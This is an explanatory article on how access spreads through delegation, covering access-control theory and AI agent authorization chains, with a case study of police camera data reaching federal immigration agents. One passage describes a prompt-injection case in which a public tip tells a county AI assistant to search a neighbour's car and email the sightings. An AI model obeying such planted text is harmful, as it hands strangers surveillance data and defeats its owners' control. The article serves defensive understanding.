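# How Access Spreads Through Partner Agreements and AI Agents

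## Permission, authority and delegation

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may use a resource, such as a file, a database or a camera, and what they may do with it. In the simplest case, an owner admits some people and refuses others. Controlling access is harder when the people admitted have partners, contractors and software of their own. If A admits B, and B then admits C or does things at C's request, C has transitive access to A's resource, even though A may never have heard of C. Transitive access is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), because offices have long done things for each other on request, but it can now also happen through AI programs that log in with a customer's account.

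In a hypothetical case, a city keeps a database of licence plate sightings from street cameras. It signs an agreement with the neighbouring county and opens an account so that county analysts can search the database. One analyst has a contact at a federal office, which has no account and no agreement with the city. The contact sends her plate numbers, and she runs the searches and sends back the results. A year later the county buys an AI assistant. Someone sets it up with the county's username and password, and it starts running searches too.

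Nobody here has broken into anything.

### Having no permission and getting the answer anyway

The city, the county, the analyst and the federal office are all principals, meaning people, organisations or programs that can hold permissions and answer for using them. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Their glossary has a separate entry for a principal that several individuals use, and the county's account is one of these. The city can tell that the county searched, but only the county can find out which analyst ran the search.

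A permission is a directly held right to perform an operation on a resource. In *Assessment of Access Control Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2006) count each pairing of an operation with an object as a separate permission. Searching the sightings and exporting them in bulk are therefore two permissions, even though the data are the same, and the federal office has neither.

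The federal office still gets its answers because it has authority, which covers everything a principal can bring about, including through others who act at its request. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain the difference between permission and authority with a password file on a shared computer. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but Bob can read it as long as Alice sends him copies. Alice acts as Bob's proxy, and both stay within the rules, so Bob has authority to read a file that he has no permission to read. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly from behaviour (Alice passes the text along). The city's settings page covers only the arrangement. An auditor could check every line of it and correctly report that the federal office has no permission, without finding out who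 is reading the sightings.

Miller and Shapiro add that permission depends on where one draws the system's boundary, while authority does not. Suppose the county keeps its own list of outside offices whose requests its analysts will accept. The federal office has no permission if the system is only the city's database, but it does if the system includes the county's list. The office can learn the same things about a given car either way, so an owner has good reason to ask about authority first.

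The meaning of "authority" varies in the newer literature. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, uses it for the resources a principal *may* access and the effects it *may* produce. By that definition, the federal office has no authority, and there is no term for the access it does have.

### Three ways for access to spread

According to NIST's glossary, under the common arrangement where owners decide who gets access, a party with access may be able to pass the information to others or grant them its privileges. The analyst's favours are another possibility, since she carries out someone else's request without passing on any right. How much the city can do depends heavily on which of these is happening.

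Delegation means letting another principal use some or all of one's permissions, and several such grants in a row make a delegation chain. For example, the county might ask the city to open an account for the federal office or, if the city's software lets partners admit other partners, open one itself. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, sets two conditions for calling a grant delegation. The grantor must be able to revoke the recipient's access separately, and it must be possible to attribute each use to the recipient. The city is in its strongest position when both conditions hold, because the federal office appears by name in its settings and search log, and the city can remove that office without affecting the county's access.

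If the analyst tells her contact the county's password, neither condition holds. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to lending a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The doorman cannot tell the two of you apart, and the only way to shut your friend out is to change the code for both of you. Likewise, the city's log would show only the county's name.

When a county analyst runs a search for someone else, the city can see the search but not whom it is for. Bucci and colleagues describe an everyday example in which Bob asks Alice to add Carol to the list of people who may open Alice's file. The log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. The city could demand a reason for each search, but it would have to rely on what the analyst types. It can also close the county's account or limit what the account can search. That would end or reduce the favours, but it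 would do the same to the county's own investigations.

Copying is the hardest to deal with. Suppose the analyst exports a month of sightings and emails the spreadsheet to her contact. The city may notice the export, but it will not notice that email or any later ones. Closing the county's account won't help either, because revoking access cannot recall information that a recipient already has, as Zhou and Zhang point out. The city's only real chance to prevent this is when it decides whether to offer exports at all. Copies do at least become outdated, since the spreadsheet ends on the day she made it, while an analyst willing to help can answer a question about this morning. But the two are hard to separate, because each answer she sends is itself a small copy, and a few thousand answers amount to a spreadsheet.

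The city could add a clause forbidding the county to pass its access on, but Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans make systems less secure, because people get round them by lending a login or running requests for each other, and both hide who was responsible. They argue from experience, in an unfinished draft, and offer no measurements. They also grant that most people will respect a stated preference unless they have a good reason not to. Still, their argument is hard to dismiss, because a technical block on delegation closes the only route the city can monitor while leaving these workarounds open.

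### Rights that come with a name, and rights that come with the request

Once the assistant has the county's password, what it can do depends on how the city's database checks requests. The database most likely uses an access list, which is attached to a resource and names who may use it and how. The software identifies the requester, looks up the name, and allows or refuses the request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone it recognises. They call the result ambient authority, which is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A program acting under the county's name has all of the county's rights in every request, whether or not the task needs them.

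Miller and Shapiro show the drawback of this with two Unix commands that do the same job. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names as plain text. To open the files, it needs the user's rights over every file the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands the program two open connections. The program needs only those connections. On ordinary systems it still runs with the user's full rights, but a designer could limit it to the connections and the command would still work.

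Like `cp`, the county's assistant gets more access than its task requires. When someone asks about one plate, the assistant logs in as the county. While logged in, it can search for any plate on any date, and it can export all the records if the county is allowed to.

The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that its holder presents with a request as sufficient proof of authorization. The analyst would give the assistant a ticket good for one plate over one week, and the assistant would have no other access to misuse. Because a program must specify which right it is using, capabilities also help prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted intermediary uses its own permissions for a party not entitled to the result.

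Tickets can spread beyond their owner's control, which matters a good deal for partner agreements. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes a user called Doe who gives Smith a capability. Smith can copy it and hand out the copies without Doe's permission or knowledge, and Doe would have to track down every copy to find out who can now reach the data. One remedy is to mark a capability as uncopyable, which stops the spread but reduces flexibility. Miller and colleagues reply that the objection applies only to tickets that anyone can give to anyone. In the systems they favour, one program can pass a capability to another only if it already holds a capability to reach that program, so an owner can prevent the spread by leaving out the connection. This seems to solve the problem within a single computer system, but it helps much less between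 organisations, because a county analyst can always telephone a federal office.

Web services commonly use something in between. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that many of them follow, begins with the problems of giving an outside application the owner's password, all of which apply to the county's assistant. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs for as long as the password lasts. The owner cannot shut out one application without shutting out all the others, and a break-in at any of them exposes everything the password protects.

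OAuth replaces the password with a token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. Each token has a scope, which limits the grant to particular operations, resources, times and purposes. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photographs from a photo-sharing site. She logs in with a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token, so the printing service never receives her password. The city could likewise issue the assistant a token that allows only searches and expires after thirty days. It could then distinguish the assistant's searches from the analysts' and cancel the token without affecting anyone else's access.

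But a scope limits a program only to the extent that the system checks it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows a program to send one summary to one person. The system reduces this permission to a credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and will then deliver any message to anyone.

### Why people want access to travel

Transitive access can be useful. A car stolen in the city may be in another state by evening, and investigators will then need sightings from places with which they have no agreement. In the United States, fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies pool information, exist largely to meet such needs. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* acknowledges that a recipient who passes access along is sometimes doing "exactly what the original grantor intended". Asking the owner each time is slow, and people tend to work around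 it. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Bob wants Carol to have a file, but Alice is not around to add her, so Bob gives Carol his login. Better controls can also increase sharing. Hu and colleagues note that an owner who can open a small part of a collection may agree to do so when sharing all of it would seem too risky.

The other reason is the division of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires an AI program that hands part of a job to another program to pass on only the access that part needs. Recent proposals differ on where the access should come from. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would let an employee's assistant inherit the employee's rights to documents, so that the organisation doesn't have to write its rules twice, and would add terms about purpose and limits to each delegation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes permissions limited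 to the task instead of ambient credentials. For the county, inheritance is much less work because the analysts' rights already exist. But without firm limits, it also gives the assistant all of an analyst's access for a job that needs only a small part of it.

### What changes when the intermediary is an AI system

The county's assistant is an agent, a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is an outside function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives descriptions of the available tools and produces a structured call to one of them. Surrounding software executes the call and gives the model the result, which may affect its next step. The paper cites a count of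 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

Installing the assistant started all three kinds of spread at once. The county lent out its right by sharing a password, the assistant carries out requests for whoever is using it, and if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the sightings go there too. Zhou and Zhang treat sending records to the vendor as a disclosure that needs its own permission, since a right to read a record doesn't necessarily include a right to send it to an outside service. The city gave no such permission, and the assistant's log entries look just like an analyst's.

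An agent can also run far more searches than an analyst doing favours has time for, such as working through a list of ten thousand plates. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, so the one that ran a search may be gone before anyone reads the log. Bucci and colleagues argue that safeguards built around the pace of human error cannot keep up. They also doubt that agents can keep a password secret or that the threat of punishment would restrain them. These differences make it awkward to treat an agent as a principal. Surapani and colleagues include agents among the principals, beneath the human user and the organisation that runs the system, and want every action to be traceable to a person. Bucci and colleagues say that an agent can never be the responsible party, but also find it unfair to blame a user whose innocent request the agent carried out badly. Agents are easier to police than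 people in one respect, because an agent's search has to pass through a tool call, which software can check on the spot, whereas no software checks a request made by telephone between colleagues.

The most important change for authority is that the text an agent reads can steer it. A language model receives instructions and source material as one stream of text. Text in the material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a trusted directory, which gives the address of a recipient the user has already approved, from a retrieved document containing a request to copy in someone else. Both are relevant to the task, and neither should be able to add recipients, but an agent may act on either. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent needs permission to open an email inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. Suppose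 the county's assistant reads tips from the public, and one ends with a request to look up a neighbour's car and email the sightings to a given address. An analyst would probably find that odd. If the assistant complies, the writer of the tip has authority over the city's cameras, even though their only contact with the city or the county was filling in a form.

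## Working out who can reach what

The city's settings page lists neither the writer of the tip nor the federal office, so the city needs another way to find out who can reach its sightings. Access control theory covers current access and also whether C could ever obtain a particular right to A's resource, given the rights people hold today and the rules for passing them on. The simplest method is to draw the grants as a graph and look for a path.

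### Grants as a graph

Access can be drawn as a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. The points are principals and resources, and an arrow from X to Y means that X can use Y or get Y to act for it. The county has an arrow to the city's database because it has an account. The federal office has an arrow to the county because a county analyst runs searches for it. Following the arrows from the federal office leads to the county and then to the database, so the office has transitive access, which computer scientists call reachability. To find everyone who can reach the database, a program starts there and follows the arrows backwards, visiting each point once.

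Suppose the city shares its database with 50 agencies, and each agency runs searches for 10 outside organizations. The settings page lists 50 names, but up to 500 organizations that the city never approved can get answers. If each of those passes answers to 10 more, up to 5,000 additional organizations can get them too.

These are upper limits, because the agencies help some of the same outside bodies. If all 50 agencies help the same 10 bodies, the total is 10. If each body has contacts at four agencies, the 500 arrangements involve only 125 bodies. Some of these bodies may be among the 50 agencies the city approved, which would lower the total further. But overlap makes each outside body harder to shut out. A body with contacts at four agencies still has three routes to the database after the city closes one agency's account.

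Checking partners one at a time will not reveal these routes. A similar problem, which security researchers call cascade vulnerability, occurs in networks of computers with government-style accreditation. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) examines whether an opponent can use the links between systems to pass data improperly without defeating any system strong enough to be trusted with that flow. Each system may have passed its own inspection, so the search has to cover the whole network.

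*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a permission graph in which the AI agent is also a point with its own arrows. In its example, User A may open her own calendar but not User B's. If one assistant serves both users, it needs arrows to both calendars, which creates a path from User A through the assistant to User B's calendar. Whether she can use that path depends on what the assistant and the calendar service check. A path therefore shows which checks to examine, and the absence of a path is reassuring only if the graph includes every arrow.

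### Why there is no general test

Searching the graph is easy while the arrows stay put. But the county may be able to admit a partner, which may then admit others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked how far anyone can predict the spread of rights in a system that keeps changing. They record the current rights in an access matrix, which has a row for each active party (a subject) and a column for each thing it might use (an object). A small part of the city's matrix might look like this:

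| | Sightings database | County case files |
|---|---|---|
| City | own, search, export | |
| County | search, export | own, read |
| Federal office | | |

Commands change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a short list of operations. These can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might enter the search right for Y if X may search the database. The county can use that command to fill the federal office's empty cell in a single step.

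Harrison and colleagues call a starting position safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not already contain it. Almost every useful system fails this test, because owners are supposed to be able to grant rights. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the owner, and anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on, from the matrix before running the test. The city would delete itself and ask whether the county and the remaining parties could spread the search right on their own.

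Their main result is that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no program can take every system of this kind and always return a correct yes or no. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no program can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

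- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next square.
- The symbol on a square becomes a right that its subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the square it is reading.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command, which creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

The right that stands for the final state can appear in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always decide safety could therefore also predict whether any given machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had proved impossible.

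The city may still be able to check its own database. If only the city can enter search rights, deleting the city from the matrix leaves no command that could spread them, and the system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where designers can prove that their own grammar is unambiguous even though no program can decide this for every grammar. The result is a bigger obstacle for a software company whose customers write their own sharing rules. If those rules can be as flexible as these commands, the company cannot build a checker that works for every customer.

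Restricting the commands only partly solves the problem. Harrison and colleagues proved that a program can decide safety if each command performs only one operation, but a single command in such a system could not both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard this case is. Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states, but checking them would probably take time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. The question is also decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite, but they too can have too many possible states to check in practice.

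Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that sixty years of access control has assumed that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests. Agents break this assumption because they choose their requests as they work. This has only a limited effect on the safety question, because Harrison and colleagues already allow any command in any order. It matters more when the owner decides whom to delete from the matrix as trustworthy. The city might reasonably delete a county analyst it has worked with for years, but it should leave in an assistant that may obey an instruction in a public tip.

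### A model with a quick answer

The take-grant model avoids the difficulty by fixing the rules in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out a slightly simplified version with four rules:

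- **Take:** if X has a take right over Y, X can copy any right that Y holds.
- **Grant:** if X has a grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X holds.
- **Create:** X can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can delete its own rights over Y.

Only subjects can apply the rules. Objects, such as folders, can hold rights but cannot act. A contractor who manages the county's stored passwords has something like a take right over the county, since the contractor can use any login stored with them.

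Suppose instead that the federal office has only a grant right over the county. It can give the county things, but it cannot help itself to anything the county has. The county can search the city's database. If the two cooperate, the office can still get the search right in four steps, which follow an example of Snyder's:

1. The federal office creates a folder and keeps take and grant rights over it.
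2. The office gives the county the grant right over the folder.
3. The county puts its search right in the folder, much as someone might save a login in a shared document.
4. The office takes the search right from the folder.

The office ended up with the county's search right, although the arrow it started with seemed to let rights pass only towards the county. Bishop explains in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that two cooperating subjects joined by a take or grant arrow can share rights whichever way the arrow points and whichever of the two rights it carries. Subjects connected by such arrows form an island, and any right that one of them holds is available to all of them.

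Direction matters when a passive object lies between two islands. Rights can cross if one office can put them in a folder and another can take them out, but not if both can only take, because neither can put anything in. Bishop uses the term "bridge" for a route that lets rights cross. To find out whether the federal office could ever get the right to search, a program looks for a chain of islands and bridges from the office to someone who already has that right. If the recipient or the holder is itself a passive object, the chain also needs a suitable link at that end.

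This search is quick because no later change can open a route between parts of the graph that had none at the start. A new folder connects to the rest of the graph only through its creator, so the program can check the creator instead. Deleting a right never helps anyone obtain one. The program can therefore answer a question about every possible future by searching the current graph. This method doesn't work for the general commands of Harrison and colleagues, because a command can require several rights in particular places and then change them, which is enough to simulate a computer.

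A yes from the take-grant model means that the right could spread if everyone on the route cooperated, not that anyone has passed it on or intends to. A no is more useful because it means that no sequence of the four rules could deliver the right, whatever the parties want. Snyder also studied what happens when the original holders refuse to give a right away. In the example, the federal office could not get the right if the county refused, because nobody has a take right over the county. The password contractor, however, would not need the county's consent. Snyder shows how to count the smallest number of parties that must act, which is two in the folder example. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) suggests that this number might indicate how likely a transfer is, because large groups are harder to recruit.

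The take-grant model gives a quick answer but describes the rules crudely. A grant right lets the county pass on every right it holds, so the city cannot write "searches but not exports" or "only to agencies in this state". The richer model in *Overlaying Governance* includes delegation that stops after a set number of steps and delegation that needs approval from several principals. The city might want both, but they go beyond the four take-grant rules, and the proof does not cover them. The take-grant model still has some practical use. Bishop's doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, added three extensions, applied the model to an existing computer system to look for security weaknesses, and derived ways to fix them.

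### Adding favours and copies

The folder example ended with the federal office holding a search right. If the analyst instead runs searches for the office as a favour, the office never holds that right, and the four take-grant rules do not cover this case.

Bishop and Snyder handle this by adding dashed arrows to the graph to show the movement of information. In their example, Baker and Charlie share a mailbox file. Baker cannot read one of Charlie's files, so he asks Charlie to copy its contents into the mailbox and reads them there. Bishop and Snyder then add a dashed arrow from Baker to Charlie's file. A third user, Abel, has a take right over Baker. He uses it to take Baker's right to read the mailbox and reads the same contents, though Charlie may have believed he was sharing only with Baker. Abel's route to the file depends on both a right and a favour, so a list of only rights or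 only favours would not show all of it.

Bishop and Snyder give four rules for adding dashed arrows. Information can reach X from Z in any of these ways:

- Z writes to a place that X can read.
- A go-between reads from Z and writes to X.
- X reads from someone who reads from Z.
- Z writes to someone who then writes to X.

The analyst can pass information from the database to her contact because she reads the database and writes to the contact's inbox. Bishop and Snyder proved that a program can search for routes that combine rights and information as quickly as it can search for routes that use rights alone. A graph can therefore show favours like this, provided it includes the inbox and the analyst's access to it.

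Harrison and colleagues also use the access matrix to represent an "indirect" right, which lets one subject read through another that has permission. They model each use of this right as a command that enters a read right in the matrix and immediately deletes it. The matrix is the same before and after the command, so an auditor who compared the city's settings on Monday and Friday would find no change. The read right's brief appearance during the command identifies the leak.

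Copies fit the graph less well. A dashed arrow to the database doesn't show whether the contact can get current information or only has a spreadsheet from last year. Bishop and Snyder note that a copy may also be incomplete or inaccurate. It makes more sense to add the spreadsheet to the graph as a separate resource, with an arrow from everyone who can open it. Deleting the county's arrow to the database then leaves the contact's arrow to the spreadsheet in place, just as the contact would still have the spreadsheet in reality. But the city can only add these arrows if it knows the spreadsheet exists.

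Telephones cause the opposite problem. Almost any analyst can ring almost any office, so a graph with an arrow for every possible call would show that everyone can reach everything. That would be true if everyone cooperated, but it would not help the city decide which account to close. Bishop and Snyder assume perfect cooperation throughout, which they concede may be prudent but is perhaps not very realistic. The mathematics can only follow arrows that someone has already found, so for favours the city needs evidence of what its partners actually do, such as the reasons they give for searches or records of whom they searched for.

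### How much access should reach the end of a chain

A path shows that access can reach an agent, but a service must also decide what to let that agent do. Suppose a user asks an orchestrating agent, which divides up work among other agents, to check an invoice. It passes the job to a sub-agent. The three have different permissions, and two possible rules for combining them give very different results:

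| | Read mail | Read invoices | Pay | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | | yes | | |
| Orchestrating agent | yes | yes | yes | |
| Sub-agent | | yes | yes | yes |
| **Result if the service takes the intersection** | | yes | | |
| **Result if it checks only the sub-agent** | | yes | yes | yes |

The intersection contains only the permissions that everyone in the chain has, which here leaves {read invoices}. If the service checks only the sub-agent's permissions, all three remain available. A user who is only allowed to read invoices can then cause a payment or refund, either by asking for one or because an agent misunderstands the job. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, so checking each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

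Intersection guarantees that adding another agent can never increase the final access. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, states the underlying principle that delegation may copy or narrow what the user granted but may not create or widen it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies intersection to resources, types of action and classes of data. Its scopes also list forbidden combinations of actions, and each agent's list is added to the earlier ones in the chain, so no later agent can drop a restriction. The scopes can be combined in any order with the same result.

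The rule blocks legitimate work in which the helper is meant to have a right that the requester lacks. It also doesn't account for what the job needs. If all three parties could make payments, the sub-agent would keep that permission even for a job that only involves reading. Nor does the rule cover limits that aren't set as permissions. For example, a user may tell the orchestrating agent not to contact the supplier, and the agent may leave that out when it describes the job to the sub-agent. *MasDrift* calls this kind of loss authorization drift, and it can happen without an attacker.

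To calculate the intersection, the service must also be able to identify everyone in the chain. Surapani and colleagues describe a sub-agent that receives a partial description of a task and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on, but not the user. The tool can confirm that the credential is valid but can't look up the user's permissions. In practice, such a service uses the last agent's own rights, even if its designers intended otherwise.

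The chain a request came through also matters. Suppose a manager with permission to read and refund invoices uses the same sub-agent directly. The intersection is {read invoices, refund} for her requests but still {read invoices} for the first user's. If the sub-agent pools the permissions it has received from both, the first user may get a refund on the manager's authority. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each delegation path. The agent's permissions at a given moment can never exceed this limit, but they can shrink if another agent on the path appears to be compromised.

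### Conditions for safe delegation

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats such chains as a problem separate from prompt injection. Even if no text could trick an agent, the system would still have to keep its access rules intact while agents fetched data, handed out tasks and combined results. Tallam finds two simple rules inadequate. Letting every agent inherit all the user's rights gives most agents more than they need, while having each agent work only under its own identity may leave it unable to finish the job. Tallam calls the second rule conservative, but in the invoice example it allows more access than the first, because it makes payments and refunds available to a user who has permission for neither.

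Tallam sets four conditions for a better rule:

- Each agent's effective authority has limits, and an auditor can check them.
- Authority does not build up as the chain gets longer.
- The original user's authorization is necessary for access further down the chain, but not sufficient.
- Someone can revoke the delegation at any point in the chain.

Intersection keeps only the permissions that the user and every agent in the chain have, so adding an agent can't expand access. This meets the second and third conditions. Intersection also sets the limits that the first condition requires, but an auditor still needs a record of the chain. Revocation works only if the service recalculates the intersection when someone's rights change. Relying on the last agent's own rights fails the third condition because it ignores the user's permissions.

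The analyst's favours also fail the third condition, because the city has not authorized the federal office. The conditions set out what should happen here but give the city no way to enforce it. A payment service can refuse a request without the user's name, but the county's searches arrive under a name the city has approved.

Even within one computer system, agents can meet the conditions on access and still produce incomplete work. Tallam describes an analyst who asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. An orchestrating agent sends a retrieval agent for the documents, and another agent writes the summary. The retrieval agent can open the main deal files but not a restricted workspace, which contains a memo about a possible liability. The summary should leave out the memo, but if it looks complete, the analyst may value the company wrongly. The system must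 therefore tell her that a relevant source is missing.

Tallam proposes requirements rather than a finished design, and the evidence comes from three faults in one business AI platform. In one, the software failed to confine a user's session to a particular workspace and continued with the user's general login, which gave broader access. In another, the system reported that a user had successfully entered a workspace even though the restriction had not taken effect. The third let an add-on component present valid credentials even though nobody had verified the software image it ran from. Engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed. Tallam acknowledges that three cases don't prove the model, but they do show that the access software actually uses can differ from any graph drawn from its settings. The city could draw an arrow for the county assistant's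 limited access, search the graph correctly and still get the wrong answer because the software had used broader access without reporting it.

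## How police data-sharing agreements extend access

For two decades, American police agencies have run offices where officers from different agencies look up information for each other. More recently, thousands of agencies have joined a camera network that lets them search one another's records directly. Federal immigration officers have obtained data through both, including data from places whose laws limit how local police can help with deportations.

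### Fusion centers and their agreements

Congress authorized fusion centers in 2004 to bring local, state and federal officers together, on the promise that they would prevent terrorism. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against police surveillance, counts 80 of them, with combined budgets of more than $400 million a year. Fifty-nine share premises with a state, county or city police department. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) plays a central part even in centers led by local police. DHS also oversees Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, and the Border Patrol. A US Senate investigation in 2012 found that the centers had not identified any terrorist plots, and their work has since ranged from drug cases to petty theft.

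The Department of Justice's *Fusion Center Guidelines*, which predate their 2023 library listing, recommend a governing body that represents the center's members, a published privacy policy, non-disclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding. These memoranda are written agreements between agencies about what each will provide and on what terms. Both police and private companies can take part.

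Sharing data through a central office reduces paperwork, because 30 agencies need only 30 agreements instead of the 435 they would need to share with each other directly. But each agency approves the central office rather than the 29 other agencies, and its data may then reach agencies that join later.

Information can leave a center in several ways. An analyst may have an account on a partner's database, the center may pay for a commercial service and run searches for its members, or someone may email a colleague. According to the Project, 98% of centers give participants access to DHS or FBI databases. ICE has also used the centers' subscriptions to CLEAR and TLO, two commercial services that compile people's addresses, relatives and past locations.

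The clearest example of an emailed favour comes from Orange County, California. In March 2018 an ICE employee emailed the county's fusion center a licence plate to search, and an officer there sent back the one police sighting on file. ICE already had a contract with Motorola, which runs a national plate database, but the contract kept deportation officers out of records from places that had opted out. The center's staff could still search those records, so ICE could get them without having permission to search them itself, as long as someone at the center would run the search. The ICE employee asked again in April, and the center found only commercial sightings since January. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) notes that in 2019 its Northern California branch described such requests to friendly officers.

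In Colorado in November 2019, an ICE agent who wanted a facial recognition search wrote to an ICE officer assigned to the state's fusion center. The officer forwarded the request to staff at the center and the motor vehicle department, noting that it had no case number yet. A motor vehicle employee passed it to colleagues, asking, "Can you hook this brother up?" Within an hour, one of them reported a match from Clearview, a commercial facial recognition service. Around 2019, an ICE agent in South Dakota also made at least ten requests through that state's fusion center for help tracking immigrants there and in Minnesota and California.

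The Project also describes two undated cases. A Vermont analyst asked the motor vehicle department for a facial recognition search on a woman accused of overstaying her visa. In Boston, the local side started the exchange, and the fusion center reported 135 children to ICE over three years after incidents at school. The dated emails, which became public through leaks and records requests, are now seven or eight years old. They show that officers did such favours, but not how common the favours were or whether they continue.

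### From one agency's cameras to a national network

At a fusion center, someone has to answer each request. Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017, lets police search the data themselves. It sells solar-powered cameras that photograph every passing car, and its software reads the plates and stores the results in a central database. Officers can search by plate or by description, such as a car's colour, roof rack or bumper stickers. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, is the most detailed study of who searches the cameras. It reports that by October 2025 the company was advertising more than 80,000 of them in 49 states.

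Each customer has its own "network", made up of its cameras and software, and decides who else can search it:

1. With sharing off, only the agency's own officers can search its cameras.
2. With one-to-one sharing, the agency picks particular organizations, and each of those can search.
3. With statewide or radius sharing, the agency admits other police agencies in its state or within a chosen distance.
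4. With national lookup, it admits agencies across the country by ticking a single box.

National lookup gives access to organizations that the agency has never individually approved, as RANGE Media, a Spokane news outlet, explains. The agency grants access to a category of users, but Flock controls who belongs to that category and can add or remove a whole class of users without anyone at the agency changing the settings.

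In Renton, a suburb of Seattle, the police department's sharing report listed 91 organizations whose networks the department could search, but its officers' searches covered up to 6,511 networks. Flock's private customers can also give police access to their cameras, although the company says these customers cannot search police cameras in return. Police in Yakima, Washington, had access to the cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them in other states.

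### What the Washington records contained

In July 2025 the University of Washington Center for Human Rights sent public records requests to 48 police agencies in Washington state that used Flock. The researchers asked for each agency's sharing settings, logs of searches by its own officers, and logs of searches of its cameras by outsiders. They had reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions when they published in October, and their table gives complete results for 21 agencies. Several cities refused to release logs, arguing that the logs weren't public records because nobody there had ever looked at them.

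At least eight agencies had the Border Patrol on their one-to-one sharing lists at some point in 2025. Six of the eight released their logs of outside searches, and all six logs contained Border Patrol searches. The researchers call this one-to-one sharing the "front door", though it may not always have been a deliberate choice. Police officials in Auburn and Lakewood, two of the eight, told Government Technology that they hadn't known about the federal searches until the researchers contacted them.

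The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of another ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it to do so. The researchers call this the "back door". Across the state, dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches between 9 May and 24 August 2025. Some gave reasons that suggested a criminal case, such as "narcotics trafficking". Others typed "immigration" or vague reasons such as "targeting".

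A "side door" search is one that local officers run for someone else. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches covering 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. At least ten other Washington agencies had matching entries in their logs. Even if an agency had refused to share data with ICE, a neighbouring agency it trusted could therefore still search its cameras on ICE's behalf.

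Other Washington departments ran searches for the Postal Inspection Service and for Homeland Security Investigations, a DHS agency that has traditionally dealt with crimes such as trafficking. These searches are harder to classify because both agencies investigate ordinary crimes but were also reportedly helping with immigration enforcement in 2025, and the logs don't show which kind of case a search was for. According to a local blog that the researchers cite, federal agents emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 asking for someone to run a Flock search for them, and officers in several jurisdictions did.

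### How the Border Patrol reached the other ten

Nobody has fully explained how the Border Patrol gained access to the ten networks. Journalists had found the same thing in Colorado in August 2025. Flock replied that it had been running a previously undisclosed pilot program, in which the Border Patrol's parent agency had asked police departments for one-to-one sharing and many had agreed. That could explain the eight agencies with the Border Patrol on their lists, but not the ten without it. Other journalists noticed that federal users could search what looked like the whole national network, and concluded that Flock had in effect given them access to all of it. Another possibility is that the departments had switched on national lookup, as reportedly happened in Syracuse, New York. The records released in Washington don't show whether any of them had.

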